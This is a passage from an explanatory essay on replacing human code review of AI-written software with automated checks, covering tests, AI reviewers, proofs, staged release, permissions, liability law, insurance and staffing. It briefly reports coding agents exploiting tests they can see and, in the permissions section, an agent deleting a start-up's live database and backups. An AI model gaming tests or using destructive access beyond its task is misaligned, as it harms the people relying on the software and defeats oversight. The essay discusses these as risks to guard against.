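| Investigation of failures | Air accident inquiries | Barely: developers and companies disclose some incidents |
| Experts who can look inside | Aircraft engineers, compiler developers | Yes, while engineers keep the necessary skill |

The comparison between AI models and compilers is weaker than it looks, because a model can turn the same request into different programs on different days. Alenezi (2026) observes in *The Rise of AI-Native Software Engineering* that earlier advances in programming kept a fixed relationship between what people wrote and what the computer ran.

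A long record of safe releases could partly make up for people's limited understanding of the work. Suppose each release has the same small chance *p* of causing a serious failure, independently of the others. The chance of *n* releases without a serious failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. Showing with 95% confidence that *p* is below one in a thousand therefore takes about 3,000 releases without a serious failure. A team that makes ten releases a day would need 300 working days, and by then it would probably be using a newer model, to which the record might not apply.

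If a thousand companies using the same model each made three releases a day and reported their failures, they could collect a record of 3,000 releases in a day. Medicine similarly pools reports of side effects. But a day's record can't reveal faults that take a year to appear, and a weakness in the model could affect all the companies at once.

Pooled records would let most people trust software they don't understand, but somebody would still have to judge the records. A drug regulator can judge a trial without knowing how to invent a medicine, but has to know how trials can mislead. Software reviewers who stopped reading code would similarly need to know how tests and incident reports can mislead. None of these experiments measured whether relying on AI weakens that skill.

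## What checks could take the place of people reading the code?

A company that stops reading its code needs other ways to catch mistakes. It could use tests written by someone other than the code's author, review by a second AI, mathematical proof, gradual release, limits on what agents can touch, and signed records of every change. Most of these checks are older than coding agents, and companies have normally used them alongside human review. In Chen and Stratton's study, approval took 56% longer after firms adopted agents, which is a strong reason to ask whether the other checks could replace human review. They already can for software whose failures are small, visible and easy to undo.

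### Tests the author can't see or change

An agent that overlooks a case when it writes the code will probably overlook it in its tests too, so the tests will pass. An independent tester that works from the requirement without seeing the code is more likely to think of that case. The agent that writes the code shouldn't be able to see or edit the tester's tests, because models can exploit them.

In property-based testing, testers state a rule, such as "never charge a card twice for the same payment number", and a computer generates thousands of random sequences of requests to look for one that breaks it, so the testers don't have to think of every case. A manager can read the rule without being able to read code. A company can also measure how good its tests are without reading them. In mutation testing, a program plants small errors in the code, such as changing "more than 30 days" to "30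 days or more", and counts how many the tests catch. Planted errors may be easier to catch than real ones, so a good result is only partly reassuring.

Tests miss whatever the requirements leave out. They also pass code that works today but will be hard to change, which is why maintainers rejected many changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests. Automatic rules can help catch hard-to-change code. *Human PR Review Is Next* (Martin, 2026) describes a tool Martin built to block typical faults of AI-written code, including duplication, needless complexity and bogus tests, before they enter a program.

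These testing methods are decades old and reliable, but using them without anyone reading the code is new. Martin, a developer, makes it a rule not to read the code in his own work. He writes the requirements and has agents turn them into tests, but he doesn't read the tests line by line either. He then tries the finished program as a customer would. Only this last test doesn't depend on AI, and one person trying a program by hand can cover very few cases.

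### A second AI as the reviewer

A second AI can review each change, send its objections to the agent that wrote it, and check the new version. This helps less if the two make the same mistakes. Suppose the agent makes an error in 5% of its changes. An independent reviewer that misses 20% of those errors would let through errors in 1% of all changes, while one that tends to miss the same errors the agent makes, and so misses 80%, would let them through in 4%.

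Martin points out that extra rounds of AI review are now very cheap, but they help little if the reviewers share the same blind spots. Suppose three quarters of the agent's errors are ones that no copy of the model would catch, and each reviewer misses a fifth of the rest. One reviewer then misses 80% of errors, and adding more reviewers can't bring that below 75%.

| Number of AI reviewers | Changes with an undetected error, independent reviewers | Changes with an undetected error, shared blind spots |
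|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 4% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 3.8% |
| 3 | 0.04% | 3.76% |

With shared blind spots, the figure never falls below 3.75%, however many reviews the company pays for.

Real reviewers seem to fall somewhere between the two columns. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, the AI reviewers together missed 8.7% of the faulty changes, less than half the share that one of them missed alone. Running a single model repeatedly can add nothing. In *The Specification as Quality Gate*, the AI reviewer approved the same faulty function five times.

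Martin therefore uses different models and gives them different information. One gets only the change, another the whole codebase, and a third only the specification. This should make them less likely to make the same mistakes, though models from different developers are trained on much of the same public code. Martin has no measurements of how much it helps. A company could measure it by giving the models old changes that later caused incidents and counting how many of them every model misses.

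AI reviewers also raise false alarms, as curl's maintainers found. An agent that responds to every objection will make unnecessary changes, each of which could introduce an error. AI review is already a commercial product and a worthwhile addition to human review, but it is unproven as a replacement because nobody has established how often it makes the same mistakes as the agents it checks.

### Proof that a program meets its specification

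Formal verification covers every possible input, which testing can't do. Someone writes the specification in a mathematical language, and someone else, or an AI, writes a proof that the program always meets it. A fairly small program called a proof checker then verifies each step. This suits AI-written code particularly well because people don't have to trust whoever wrote the proof. A sound checker rejects a false proof even if the AI that wrote it was confused or hostile.

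The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls what every other program may do. Its developers completed the main proof in 2009. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) explains that the proof shows the entire C code does what a formal specification requires, which rules out crashes and undefined behaviour.

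The developers reported in a 2009 paper that the proof took about 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of C, including the time spent building new tools. That is about 435 lines per person-year. At that rate, proving the 3,000 lines that the payment company's reviewers can read in a day would take almost seven person-years.

AI could remove most of this cost, and it has improved quickly. In the March 2026 paper on seL4, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, then among the leading models, tried to prove the same theorem from the project. Both identified the kind of proof they needed but misused a command that such proofs rely on, and failed. Since then, models have become far better at mathematics. In the title of an October article, which *ProofStudio* (2026) cites, Anthropic said that language models are making formal verification "feasible at a much larger scale".

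Researchers have also moved on to tasks closer to ordinary software work. *Vero* (2026) examines whether agents can build whole verified projects, and *SWE-Proof* (2026) examines whether they can fix real reported problems and prove the fixes correct. Proofs also need maintenance because a change to the program can invalidate them. *PROMISE* (2026), which tests AI on 223 theorems from seL4, therefore accepts a proof only if the whole section of the project around it still passes the checker.

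One use of AI-written proofs doesn't require anyone to write a specification. In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026), agents look for a faster version of an existing program and prove that the two always give the same results. The old program acts as the specification, so the agents can replace the whole algorithm. They found verified improvements in single functions and in full applications. A company could accept such a change without reading the code, but the new program would keep any bugs in the old one's results, such as a payment service charging some customers twice.

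A proof also depends on assumptions about things it doesn't cover. The original seL4 proof assumed that the compiler and hardware were correct. Later work extended the proof from the C code to the compiled program, so seL4 no longer depends on trusting the compiler, which addresses Thompson's attack for that system. Most proofs of this kind leave out speed and memory use, so a service could be provably correct and still stop responding under heavy load.

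Formal verification is a mature technique for small, critical components, though it needs specialists. It is still experimental for ordinary business software as of late 2026, but it is probably improving faster than any of the other checks.

### Gradual release and automatic reversal

When a company releases a change in stages, monitoring software can compare the new version's failures, speed and other measurements with the old version's, and automatically restore the old version if the new one does worse. TechRadar's *Here's why your Microsoft Office stopped working this week* quotes a report to customers in which Microsoft once described its own stages. A change first goes to a test group without customer data, then to Microsoft's staff, and then to customers, in five stages over several days.

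This catches faults that nobody thought to test for, provided that they appear during the trial. Suppose a fault strikes one request in 10,000, at random. The chance that it never strikes in 10,000 trial requests is

(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.37

So the company would miss it 37% of the time. Cutting that chance to 5% takes about 30,000 requests to the new version. A very large service handles that many in seconds. A shop with 20,000 payments a day that sends 1% of them to the new version would need 150 days, so staged release protects large companies much better than small ones.

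The calculation also assumes that a single failure sets off the alarm. That is realistic for something that should never happen, such as two charges with the same payment number, but not for ordinary failures. If 0.5% of payments fail anyway because of expired cards and lost connections, a million trial payments would include about 5,000 failures, give or take 70 by chance. The new fault would add 100, an increase that could easily be mistaken for chance variation. The company would need about ten million payments to see the increase clearly.

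### Microsoft's outage in November 2026

Some faults don't occur at random. On 12 November 2026, Microsoft's email service, Exchange Online, and parts of Teams and other products failed for many customers around the world. The disruption lasted from 16:20 UTC until 16:10 the next day, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*.

Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), published on 20 November, attributes the incident to a hidden Windows defect that made the gateway servers connecting users to Exchange Online stop responding under increased load. The load rose because planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from Teams had moved to the same gateways, and North American use was at its daily peak. Microsoft says its systems would normally have coped with all three together.

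In a preliminary report five days earlier, Microsoft said it had introduced the defect in July, in a fix made only for these servers. The defect caused no trouble for more than three months, as Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) explains. Tests before release missed it because the laboratory machines had fewer processor cores and handled different traffic. Microsoft usually tests on older, weaker machines because it expects them to fail first, but this defect did more damage on newer, more powerful ones, according to The Straits Times' *Microsoft bug undetected since July triggered worldwide outage* (2026).

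Three months of worldwide email is far more than 30,000 requests, so Microsoft would have seen the defect almost at once if it had caused one failure in 10,000. But the chance of a failure was close to zero until a certain load reached certain machines, and then it was very high. No number of trial requests under normal conditions would have exposed the defect. To find it, Microsoft would have had to recreate the worst conditions, for example by taking servers out of use in one region at the busiest hour.

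The automatic safeguards then made the outage worse. As servers failed, the system moved their traffic to healthy ones, which failed in turn, and in less than two hours more than 80% had stopped responding. Barriers that should have kept the failure within one region didn't work. Reversing recent updates didn't help because the faulty change was months old, and engineers took about 15 hours to start releasing a fix.

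The outage shows that staged release can miss faults even at a company with long experience of it, and an agent's mistake could stay hidden in the same way. Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes for outage affecting Outlook, Teams, and Microsoft 365* reports that Microsoft stated on 13 November that the outage was "not related to cyber or AI / agents", so it is not evidence about the quality of AI-written code.

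The release system can also fail. In the earlier incident that TechRadar describes, a defect in Microsoft's release system made it skip the test group and send a faulty change to every stage at once.

Staged release, which large online services have used for years, is probably the most dependable substitute for reading code when a company can undo the harm from a bad release. Restoring the old version of a payment service takes minutes, but it doesn't refund customers or bring back deleted records.

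### Limited permissions and signed records

Permissions limit the damage from a mistake that every other check missed. An agent fixing the duplicate check needs to read the payment code and run tests, but it doesn't need the password to the live database. A company can give it temporary access to only the systems its task requires, demand a second approval for any deletion, and keep backups in an account that no agent can reach.

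*AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026) reports that in April 2026 an agent deleted a start-up's live database and all its backups with a single command, in nine seconds. Nobody could have stepped in that quickly, but the command would have failed if the agent hadn't had permission to delete backups. Limiting an agent's permissions works whether the agent is confused, careless or under an attacker's control.

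Limiting an agent's access doesn't prevent harm it can do with the access its task requires. An agent allowed to release payment code can release code that charges people twice. The software that enforces the limits can also have flaws. ProofStudio cites a 2026 account of a way to break out of KVM, which Linux servers use to keep virtual machines apart. The technology is mature, but using it well takes discipline, because engineers are tempted to grant broad access when an agent keeps stopping to ask for it.

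Signed records show who or what made each change. The author's system computes a short fingerprint of the change and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and altering even one character of the change afterwards makes the signature invalid. For an agent's work, the record should include the model's version, its instructions, the tests the change passed, and the person or policy that approved the release.

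These records prevent anyone from altering a change between its checks and its release, and they make faults easier to trace. If a company learns that one version of a model mishandles time zones, it can find everything that version wrote. After an outage like Microsoft's, good records would help engineers search months of changes for the cause. The records can't show whether a change is any good, however. Programmers have been able to sign their changes for many years, but they have much less experience recording an agent's instructions and evidence in a form that outsiders can check.

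### Deciding that the specification is right

A valid proof can fail to cover what people care about. Suppose a shop has proved that its payment service never makes two charges with the same payment number. When a customer loses the connection and presses "Pay" again, the app on their phone is supposed to reuse the number, but it creates a new one. The service then charges the card twice while still meeting its specification, because the proof covers payment numbers rather than purchases.

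Every check on code, whether by independent testers, AI reviewers or monitoring systems, compares the software with some idea of what it should do. If that idea is wrong, they can all approve the wrong program. Mathematicians have the same problem with AI-written proofs. ProofStudio cites a 2026 paper by Hansen, *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, on why passing the proof checker Lean doesn't guarantee that the original argument in ordinary language was correct. The AI may have translated the argument into a slightly different statement and proved that instead.

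Reading the specification instead of the code may not save people much work. The top-level specification of seL4 is about 4,900 lines long, more than half the length of the C code, and it takes training to read. Short rules against the worst outcomes are more practical. For example, "No customer pays twice for one purchase" is easy to understand, though someone still has to define a purchase precisely enough to check the rule.

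AI can help people find gaps in a specification. It could list situations where the rule might differ from the shop's intentions, or show the owner twenty imaginary purchases and ask which should go through. The owner's answers would be more informative than a signature on a long document. But an AI that shared the owner's assumption about the phone app would never raise that case. Martin keeps control of the requirements for this reason, and admits he hasn't fully worked out how to keep them accurate at the speed his agents work.

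### The arguments about ending line-by-line review

Martin argues that people should stop reviewing code because human review was never as good as they remember. Some reviewers caught serious bugs, but in his experience most comments were about style and developers' egos. No number of human reviews guaranteed a program without bugs, and bugs are less of a burden now that an agent can repair them without taking up a person's time. In an experiment by Oertel and colleagues, people who were new to a program missed a third of the errors planted in it, which supports part of his argument. Reviewing every change also leaves reviewers less time for requirements, where the automatic checks are weakest.

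Woodruff uses November's outages to argue the opposite. They included Microsoft's and one that led the US aviation regulator to ground departures nationwide. He says people designed, wrote, reviewed and tested those systems in the traditional way and still couldn't foresee how they would fail. He fears that companies are now adding code nobody has read to systems nobody fully understands. He also cites a tracker of 63 major cloud outages since 2020, most of which began with a change. If the risk per change stays the same and agents triple the number of changes, outages triple too.

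The Microsoft outage doesn't support Woodruff's side well. A careful reader would probably have missed the defect, which depended on the number of processor cores and the amount of traffic. A test at full load could have found it, so the outage is a stronger argument for better checks than for more reading. Woodruff concedes that he can't name an outage caused by AI-written code, and that Amazon denied that such code caused any of its outages in March.

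His figures from Faros AI are more worrying. On teams that use AI heavily, incidents per pull request rose by 242.7%. The figures don't separate the effect of AI from other changes on those teams. But if even part of the rise is due to AI, the teams' existing checks aren't catching enough.

Martin and Woodruff agree that one drawback of giving up review is that people stop understanding the program. Martin calls this a real loss because teams learned the codebase through review, and says they would have to find another way to learn it. None of the technical checks replaces that knowledge, which an engineer will need when repairing the service at night.

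Companies could settle much of the disagreement with their own data. After changes pass all the automatic checks, experienced engineers would closely read a random sample before release. If they read 2,000 changes and found no serious errors, then probably fewer than 0.15% of changes would contain a serious error that such readers can find. People miss a third of errors in unfamiliar code, so allowing for those raises the limit to about 0.22%. A company could then compare that risk with the cost of reading everything. If the engineers kept finding serious errors, the company would know which kinds its checks were missing.

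### Where the checks are enough today

The answer depends mainly on how much harm a fault can do before someone notices and reverses it.

| Kind of software | Are the substitutes enough in late 2026? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes, personal tools and internal reports | Yes, with limited permissions | Failures affect few people, who can usually see them |
| Low-risk features of websites and apps | Yes, if the company tracks defects and can reverse a release within minutes | Staged release exposes most common faults cheaply |
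| Small components with a precise purpose, such as cryptographic arithmetic | Yes, where there is a proof and experts have checked the specification | A proof covers every input, though not every kind of attack |
| Payments, access rights and changes to stored data | Not alone | Restoring the old code doesn't undo the harm |
| Gateways and other systems that many services share | Not alone | Rare conditions can cause a failure that reaches everyone |
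| Medical devices, aircraft and cars | No | People may be hurt before any reversal, and certification rules also apply |

The checks are still worth having for the last three kinds of software, because human reviewers miss errors too. The checks could also reduce how much people have to read. If an agent proves that a change to the payment service only makes it faster, a reviewer can concentrate on whether the proof covers everything that matters.

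One program can contain several of these kinds. In the payment service, a new colour for the "Pay" button could go live without anyone reading the code, but a person should still read any change to the duplicate check. The company needs a rule for deciding which changes a person must read, and the rule shouldn't rely on the agent's description of its work. The company could list the files that handle money and customer records, and have the release system hold any change to them until a person has read it. An agent shouldn't have permission to edit that list.

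## Who answers for harm caused by software that no person wrote or read?

When every check misses a fault and it causes harm, somebody has to bear the loss. An AI can't be sued and has no money to pay compensation, however well it maintains software. The law therefore has to specify which people or companies pay, and for which losses.

Suppose a company sells online accounting software that coding agents maintain. One agent speeds up the part that matches payments to invoices. The change passes its tests, and an engineer approves it unread, along with 60 others that day. Over six weeks the new code attaches thousands of payments to the wrong invoices and overwrites the correct records, and by then the backups contain the same errors.

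A plumbing company spends €40,000 rebuilding its accounts and pays a penalty for a wrong tax return. A self-employed translator loses two years of records, and a retired couple lose their household budget. Those harmed might blame the AI developer that supplied the agent, the software company that released the update, the engineer who approved it, or an accountancy practice that ran the software for its clients.

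### The EU's new product liability law

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by their defective products, even if no one was careless. The injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. Software is a product under the Directive, whether customers install it or use it online. A manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, has someone else develop it, or sells it under their own name, so the accounting company can't escape liability by pointing out that an AI wrote the update.

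Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that a defect probably arose after the sale, but not if an update under their control caused it. Another defence covers defects that nobody could have discovered with the most advanced knowledge available, regardless of what the company knew, so it doesn't cover a fault that a careful reader of the code would have spotted.

The rules on evidence also favour people harmed by unread software. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence in an understandable form. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely, and doesn't have to explain how an AI works. The company can contest these presumptions, but that will be hard if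 it kept no record of the agent's instructions and tests.

But the Directive does almost nothing for the accounting company's customers. Only natural persons can claim, which rules out the plumbing company. The translator is a natural person, but the Directive excludes data used for professional purposes, even if the owner also uses it privately. It does cover physical property used for both, such as a laptop. The couple can claim the cost of restoring their budget, unless they can recover the budget for free.

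The Directive doesn't impose liability for purely financial losses either, so it wouldn't help a shop's customers whose cards were charged twice. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points to the same gap for companies that sell AI agents under their own brand, and reports that JPMorgan makes customers bear losses caused by its agent. The plumbing company would have to rely on its contract and on national law. National law may still help, since German courts, for instance, generally don't let standard terms exclude liability for gross negligence, even between businesses.

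It is less clear whether the AI developer is liable. The Directive makes the manufacturer of a defective component liable alongside the manufacturer of the whole product. If the agent runs inside the accounting software and sorts invoices, it is probably a component. If it only wrote the code, it is more like a machine tool in a car factory, which isn't part of the car. A claimant could argue that the agent is itself a defective product, but would have to show what was wrong with the agent as well as with the update. The engineer isn't a manufacturer, and the accountancy practice probably isn't either unless it rebrands or substantially modifies the software, though it owes its clients professional care.

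EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to bring the Directive into national law, and it covers products placed on the market after that date, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Older products stay under a 1985 law that left unclear whether software was a product. An update can make an old product count as new, but only if it changes the product substantially, which a small speed improvement probably doesn't. Courts will have to work out how this applies to an online service that changes every week.

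Some countries will also pass their laws late. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Austria's government had not put its bill before parliament by 4 December. Until a country passes its law, an injured person generally can't use the Directive directly against a private company.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Parliament and Council's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) regulates how manufacturers secure and maintain digital products, not who compensates whom. It covers installed software and any remote processing the software needs to work. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act European Commission finalises guidance* adds that remote processing is covered only if the manufacturer designed it or was responsible for it. The Act therefore covers both an accounting app and the company servers it depends on. It probably doesn't cover a service that customers use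 only through a browser, which comes under separate EU rules for cloud providers.

Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027. According to Springlex's *Article 13 Obligations of manufacturers* (2024), manufacturers will have to assess security risks, check the components they buy in, and fix vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected period of use if that is shorter. They must also keep their technical documentation for at least ten years. The Act calls for "effective and regular tests and reviews" of security but doesn't require a person to read the code, so automated checks could satisfy it if they work.

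The reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). A manufacturer must send a warning within 24 hours of learning of a severe security incident and a fuller notification within 72 hours, as ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) sets out. A final report is due within another month. The corrupted accounts may well count as a severe incident, because the definition covers damage to a product's ability to protect important data and doesn't require an attacker.

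The final report must include the likely root cause. A company whose staff have never read the code has a month or so to find that cause, probably with the help of the same agents that caused the problem. Reporting an incident doesn't in itself increase a company's liability, but breaking the Act's security requirements can. This is because under the liability Directive, a court presumes a product is defective if it violates a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred.

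### Negligence and contract in the United States

American law has no general equivalent of the Directive, and state courts decide most claims. In a negligence case, the plumbing company would have to show that the software company failed to take reasonable care.

It isn't enough to answer that everyone in the industry releases unread code. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying working radios, although most tugs didn't have them. The same judge, Learned Hand, later proposed a test for reasonable care. A precaution is required if it costs less than the harm it should prevent:

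B < P · L

B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose one in 5,000 unread changes to the invoice-matching code causes $5 million of damage, and a reader would catch two thirds of those faults. Reading a change prevents 5,000,000 ÷ 5,000 × ⅔, or about $667 of expected harm. If reading it takes an engineer an hour at $150, leaving it unread is negligent. For a change to a button's colour that could do at most $3,000 of damage, reading prevents at most 40 cents of expected harm at the same rates, so skipping it is reasonable. Courts rarely do this calculation explicitly, and few companies have the data for it, but it shows why leaving changes unread could be reasonable for one file and negligent for another.

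Even if the plumbing company proved negligence, it would probably recover little. Most states restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, especially between parties to a contract, and courts disagree about whether data is property. Strict product liability has the same restriction. Courts have also been unsure whether software is a product, though in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a chatbot app to proceed in a case about a teenager's death.

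That leaves the contract, which the software company wrote. Business software terms typically disclaim warranties, exclude indirect losses and cap damages at the fees paid over the previous year. If the plumbing company pays $50 a month, it can recover at most $600 of its loss. The AI developer's terms with the software company usually contain similar limits, so the software company can't recover much of its own loss from the developer either.

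American courts may set these limits aside for gross negligence, a much more serious lack of care than ordinary negligence. Delta Air Lines is relying on this exception in its lawsuit against the security company CrowdStrike, whose faulty update crashed millions of Windows computers in July 2024. Delta claims losses of about $500 million and alleges that testing the update on a single computer would have exposed the fault. In May 2025 a Georgia judge let the gross negligence claim proceed. CrowdStrike's lawyer expected any damages to be in the single-digit millions. A company whose AI agents released changes without testing them would face the same argument, but one that ran good automatic checks would have a much better defence, even if no person had read the code.

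| Loss | EU Directive | Likely result in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| The couple's household budget | Covers the cost of restoring it | Limited by the contract |
| The translator's records | Not covered, because the data is professional | Limited by the contract |
| The plumbing company's accounts | Not covered, because a company can't claim | Limited by the contract, unless there was gross negligence |
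| An injury after a similar update disables a car's brakes | Covered | Negligence and product liability claims available |

### Independent checks in aircraft, cars and medical devices

In industries where software can kill, regulators demand evidence before release as well as compensation afterwards. Aviation authorities accept the DO-178C standard, which sorts software by how much harm a failure could do. The most critical level has 71 objectives, and someone independent of the developer must verify 30 of them. Engineers must also be able to trace every requirement to its code and tests, and the code back to a requirement.

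An AI can write such code, since the standard mainly concerns the evidence for the result. The AI could also keep the traces up to date more easily than people can, but somebody must check that the traces are accurate and that the AI didn't invent plausible links afterwards.

Using an AI as the independent checker is harder. DO-178C allows a tool to replace a human check, but if nobody verifies the tool's output, the tool must be qualified, which means its makers must define what it is supposed to do and show that it does it. That is feasible for a program that measures test coverage or for a small proof checker, but nobody has a comparable specification for a general-purpose language model.

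For the most dangerous functions, the car industry's standard, ISO 26262, requires the assessor to be independent of the development team in management, resources and authority over release. Two agents that one team runs on one budget wouldn't meet this requirement. An agent run by another department might meet it on paper and still share the first agent's blind spots, because the requirement was written to prevent pressure from managers, not to address two reviewers having had the same training.

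Medical device rules show the limits of delegation. Since 2024, final guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration has described how manufacturers of AI-enabled devices can get a plan for future changes approved in advance, then make those changes without a new application. This resembles letting an agent release software within a policy, except that the regulator has read the policy. The EU's medical device regulation requires each manufacturer to have a qualified person responsible for compliance, a role an AI can't fill however good its checks are. The regulation also forbids the company to penalise that person for doing the job properly.

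### Insurance for AI-caused losses

Standard US general liability policies already exclude most damage to electronic data, so the accounting company would rely on professional liability insurance for technology firms. Whether that insurance pays out for an AI agent's mistake increasingly depends on the policy's wording.

In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for many American insurers, introduced optional clauses that remove generative AI from general liability cover. The insurer WR Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion, for any use of AI, in several kinds of professional and management cover. If AI agents write all of a company's code, such an exclusion could remove nearly everything the company wanted to insure. But since 2025, underwriters at Lloyd's of London have offered a policy through the start-up Armilla that pays for losses when an AI tool performs worse than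 expected.

Insurers have good reason to be cautious. Suppose 10,000 software companies each have a 1% chance per year of a $1 million claim. The insurer expects to pay $100 million a year. If the failures are independent, the total will rarely differ from that by more than $30 million. But if all the companies use the same model, and one flaw makes them all fail together, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. The average is still $100 million a year, but few insurers could survive a $10 billion loss.

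Real losses would fall between these extremes, and nobody yet has enough claims data to say where. An insurer could reduce the risk by limiting how many of its customers rely on the same model, or by charging less to companies that release changes gradually and keep good records. It would then have a financial reason to find out which checks work.

### The moral crumple zone

In the accounting case, the engineer who approved the update would mostly avoid legal liability, because employers answer for their employees' mistakes at work. The engineer could still be fired and blamed for the harm. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish described this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the person nearest a failure in an automated system may take the blame despite having had little control over what happened,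 which protects the system and its makers.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. When a light on the control panel went out, operators believed that a valve had closed, but the light showed only that a signal had been sent to close it. Early accounts blamed the operators, although the panel had misled them.

A later case is less one-sided. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety driver was looking at a phone. The car's software had detected the pedestrian more than five seconds before the crash but failed to recognise a person crossing the road, and Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation. The driver was inattentive, but Uber had designed a job that people do badly,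 which was to watch a machine that rarely needed help.

The accounting engineer approved 61 changes in an eight-hour day, or about one every eight minutes if the engineer did nothing else. If the company set that pace, the approvals mainly gave it someone to name in the incident report. Amazon's explanation of its Kiro outage as "user error" also risks blaming engineers for something they had little control over, though they may have had more control than the accounting engineer.

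It is fair to give engineers part of the blame for signing off work unread if they could have refused. A structural engineer who stamps a building's plans accepts personal responsibility, but has the time to examine them and the professional standing to say no. A company that wants meaningful signatures has to give its software engineers that time and standing. Otherwise, it should record that the change was approved under a policy and name the manager who set the policy.

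### Proposals for assigning liability

Strict liability for the company that releases the software would deal with most of these problems. The company decides how many changes go unread, and it is best placed to know what reading them would cost. If it had to pay for all the damage, it would have to compare the $150 with the $667 itself, instead of leaving a court to guess the figures years later. The EU's Directive already works this way, but only for a narrow set of losses. Its drafters excluded professional data to prevent an excessive number of lawsuits.

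I think that exclusion is too broad. A bank can negotiate with its software supplier, but a plumbing company has to accept the supplier's terms. Extending the Directive to small businesses' data, perhaps with a cap on each claim, would cover the people most likely to suffer from a bad accounting update. But it would also raise prices and might drive some small software companies out of the market.

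Shared liability would help when the software company can't pay. If the damage was €2 million and the company had only €500,000, its customers could collect the rest from the AI developer, and the two companies could then argue about how much each owes. The developer is also the only party that can see the same mistake appearing at thousands of companies that use its model and correct the model. Its best objection is that it can't control which checks those companies skip, so how much each company finally pays should depend on whether the harm came from a flaw in the model or careless use of it.

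European politicians are divided on whether to legislate further. The Commission proposed separate AI liability rules in 2022 and withdrew them in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new rules in October 2026, while the centre-right member Arba Kokalari answered that the AI Act was enough. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Socialist member Brando Benifei discusses how hard it is to assign responsibility when several companies contribute to one AI system. None of these proposals would automatically give the plumbing company a claim, because easier proof doesn't help if the law excludes the company's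 loss.

Compulsory insurance, as for cars, would make sure there is money to pay victims. It works only if insurers will sell the cover, and many are becoming less willing to. For failures that hit thousands of companies at once, a government might have to pay losses above a certain level, or make the industry share them, as American nuclear operators do. That would be hard to justify for accounting software but more reasonable for systems that hospitals or power grids depend on.

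The most radical proposal is to make the AI itself a legal person. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the EU consider this for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, and more than 150 experts signed an open letter against it the following year. The idea isn't absurd in principle, since companies are legal persons too, and they have no feelings. But unlike a company, an AI would have only the assets somebody gave it, and its owner would have every reason to give it little and let it take the blame. If the owner had to fund it properly, the arrangement would amount to compulsory insurance, except that the AI could also be sued.

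After Air Canada's website chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about a discount, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay.

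## What would companies and governments have to prepare in advance?

Compensation comes after the harm and doesn't restore a failed payment service or a hospital's drug records. Companies need to already have staff who can do that, which means keeping them even when AI agents are working well and employing those people seems wasteful. Governments also need to regulate AI developers early, because rules about automated AI research will do little good if they take effect after AI has taken over the research.

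### Enough people to repair the system

Suppose a payment operator has 12 engineers who can find and fix a fault in its core software without AI. It needs at least six so that someone is always on call and nobody is on call more than one week in six. About 10% leave each year, and a replacement takes three years to train. To stay at 12, the company must bring in about 1.2 newcomers a year, which means having three or four in training at any time.

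Now suppose the agents are so good that the company stops hiring for three years. The number of qualified engineers falls to 12 × 0.9³, or about 8.7, which still looks comfortable. But if the company then resumes hiring, nobody new will be ready for another three years, and by then it will have 12 × 0.9⁶, or about 6.4. To stay above six, it has to resume hiring while it still has at least 6 ÷ 0.9³ engineers, which rounds up to nine.

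This calculation assumes that the engineers who stay keep their skills. To be safe, the company should count only people who have recently repaired the system without AI, whatever their job titles.

### Fewer beginners

Economists disagree about whether AI is already shrinking the supply of newcomers. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, Stanford, August 2026) found employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed jobs 19% below that of their peers. *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (Banque de France, October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to *StatCan study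 finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, November 2026).

The Canadian study found that youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which is the best reason to doubt that AI is the main cause. The French and American results are easier to reconcile, since a firm can hire fewer beginners for years before its headcount changes much. Whether the cause is AI or a weak economy hardly matters to the payment operator, because if the industry trains too few 24-year-olds now, it will be short of experienced engineers in the 2030s.

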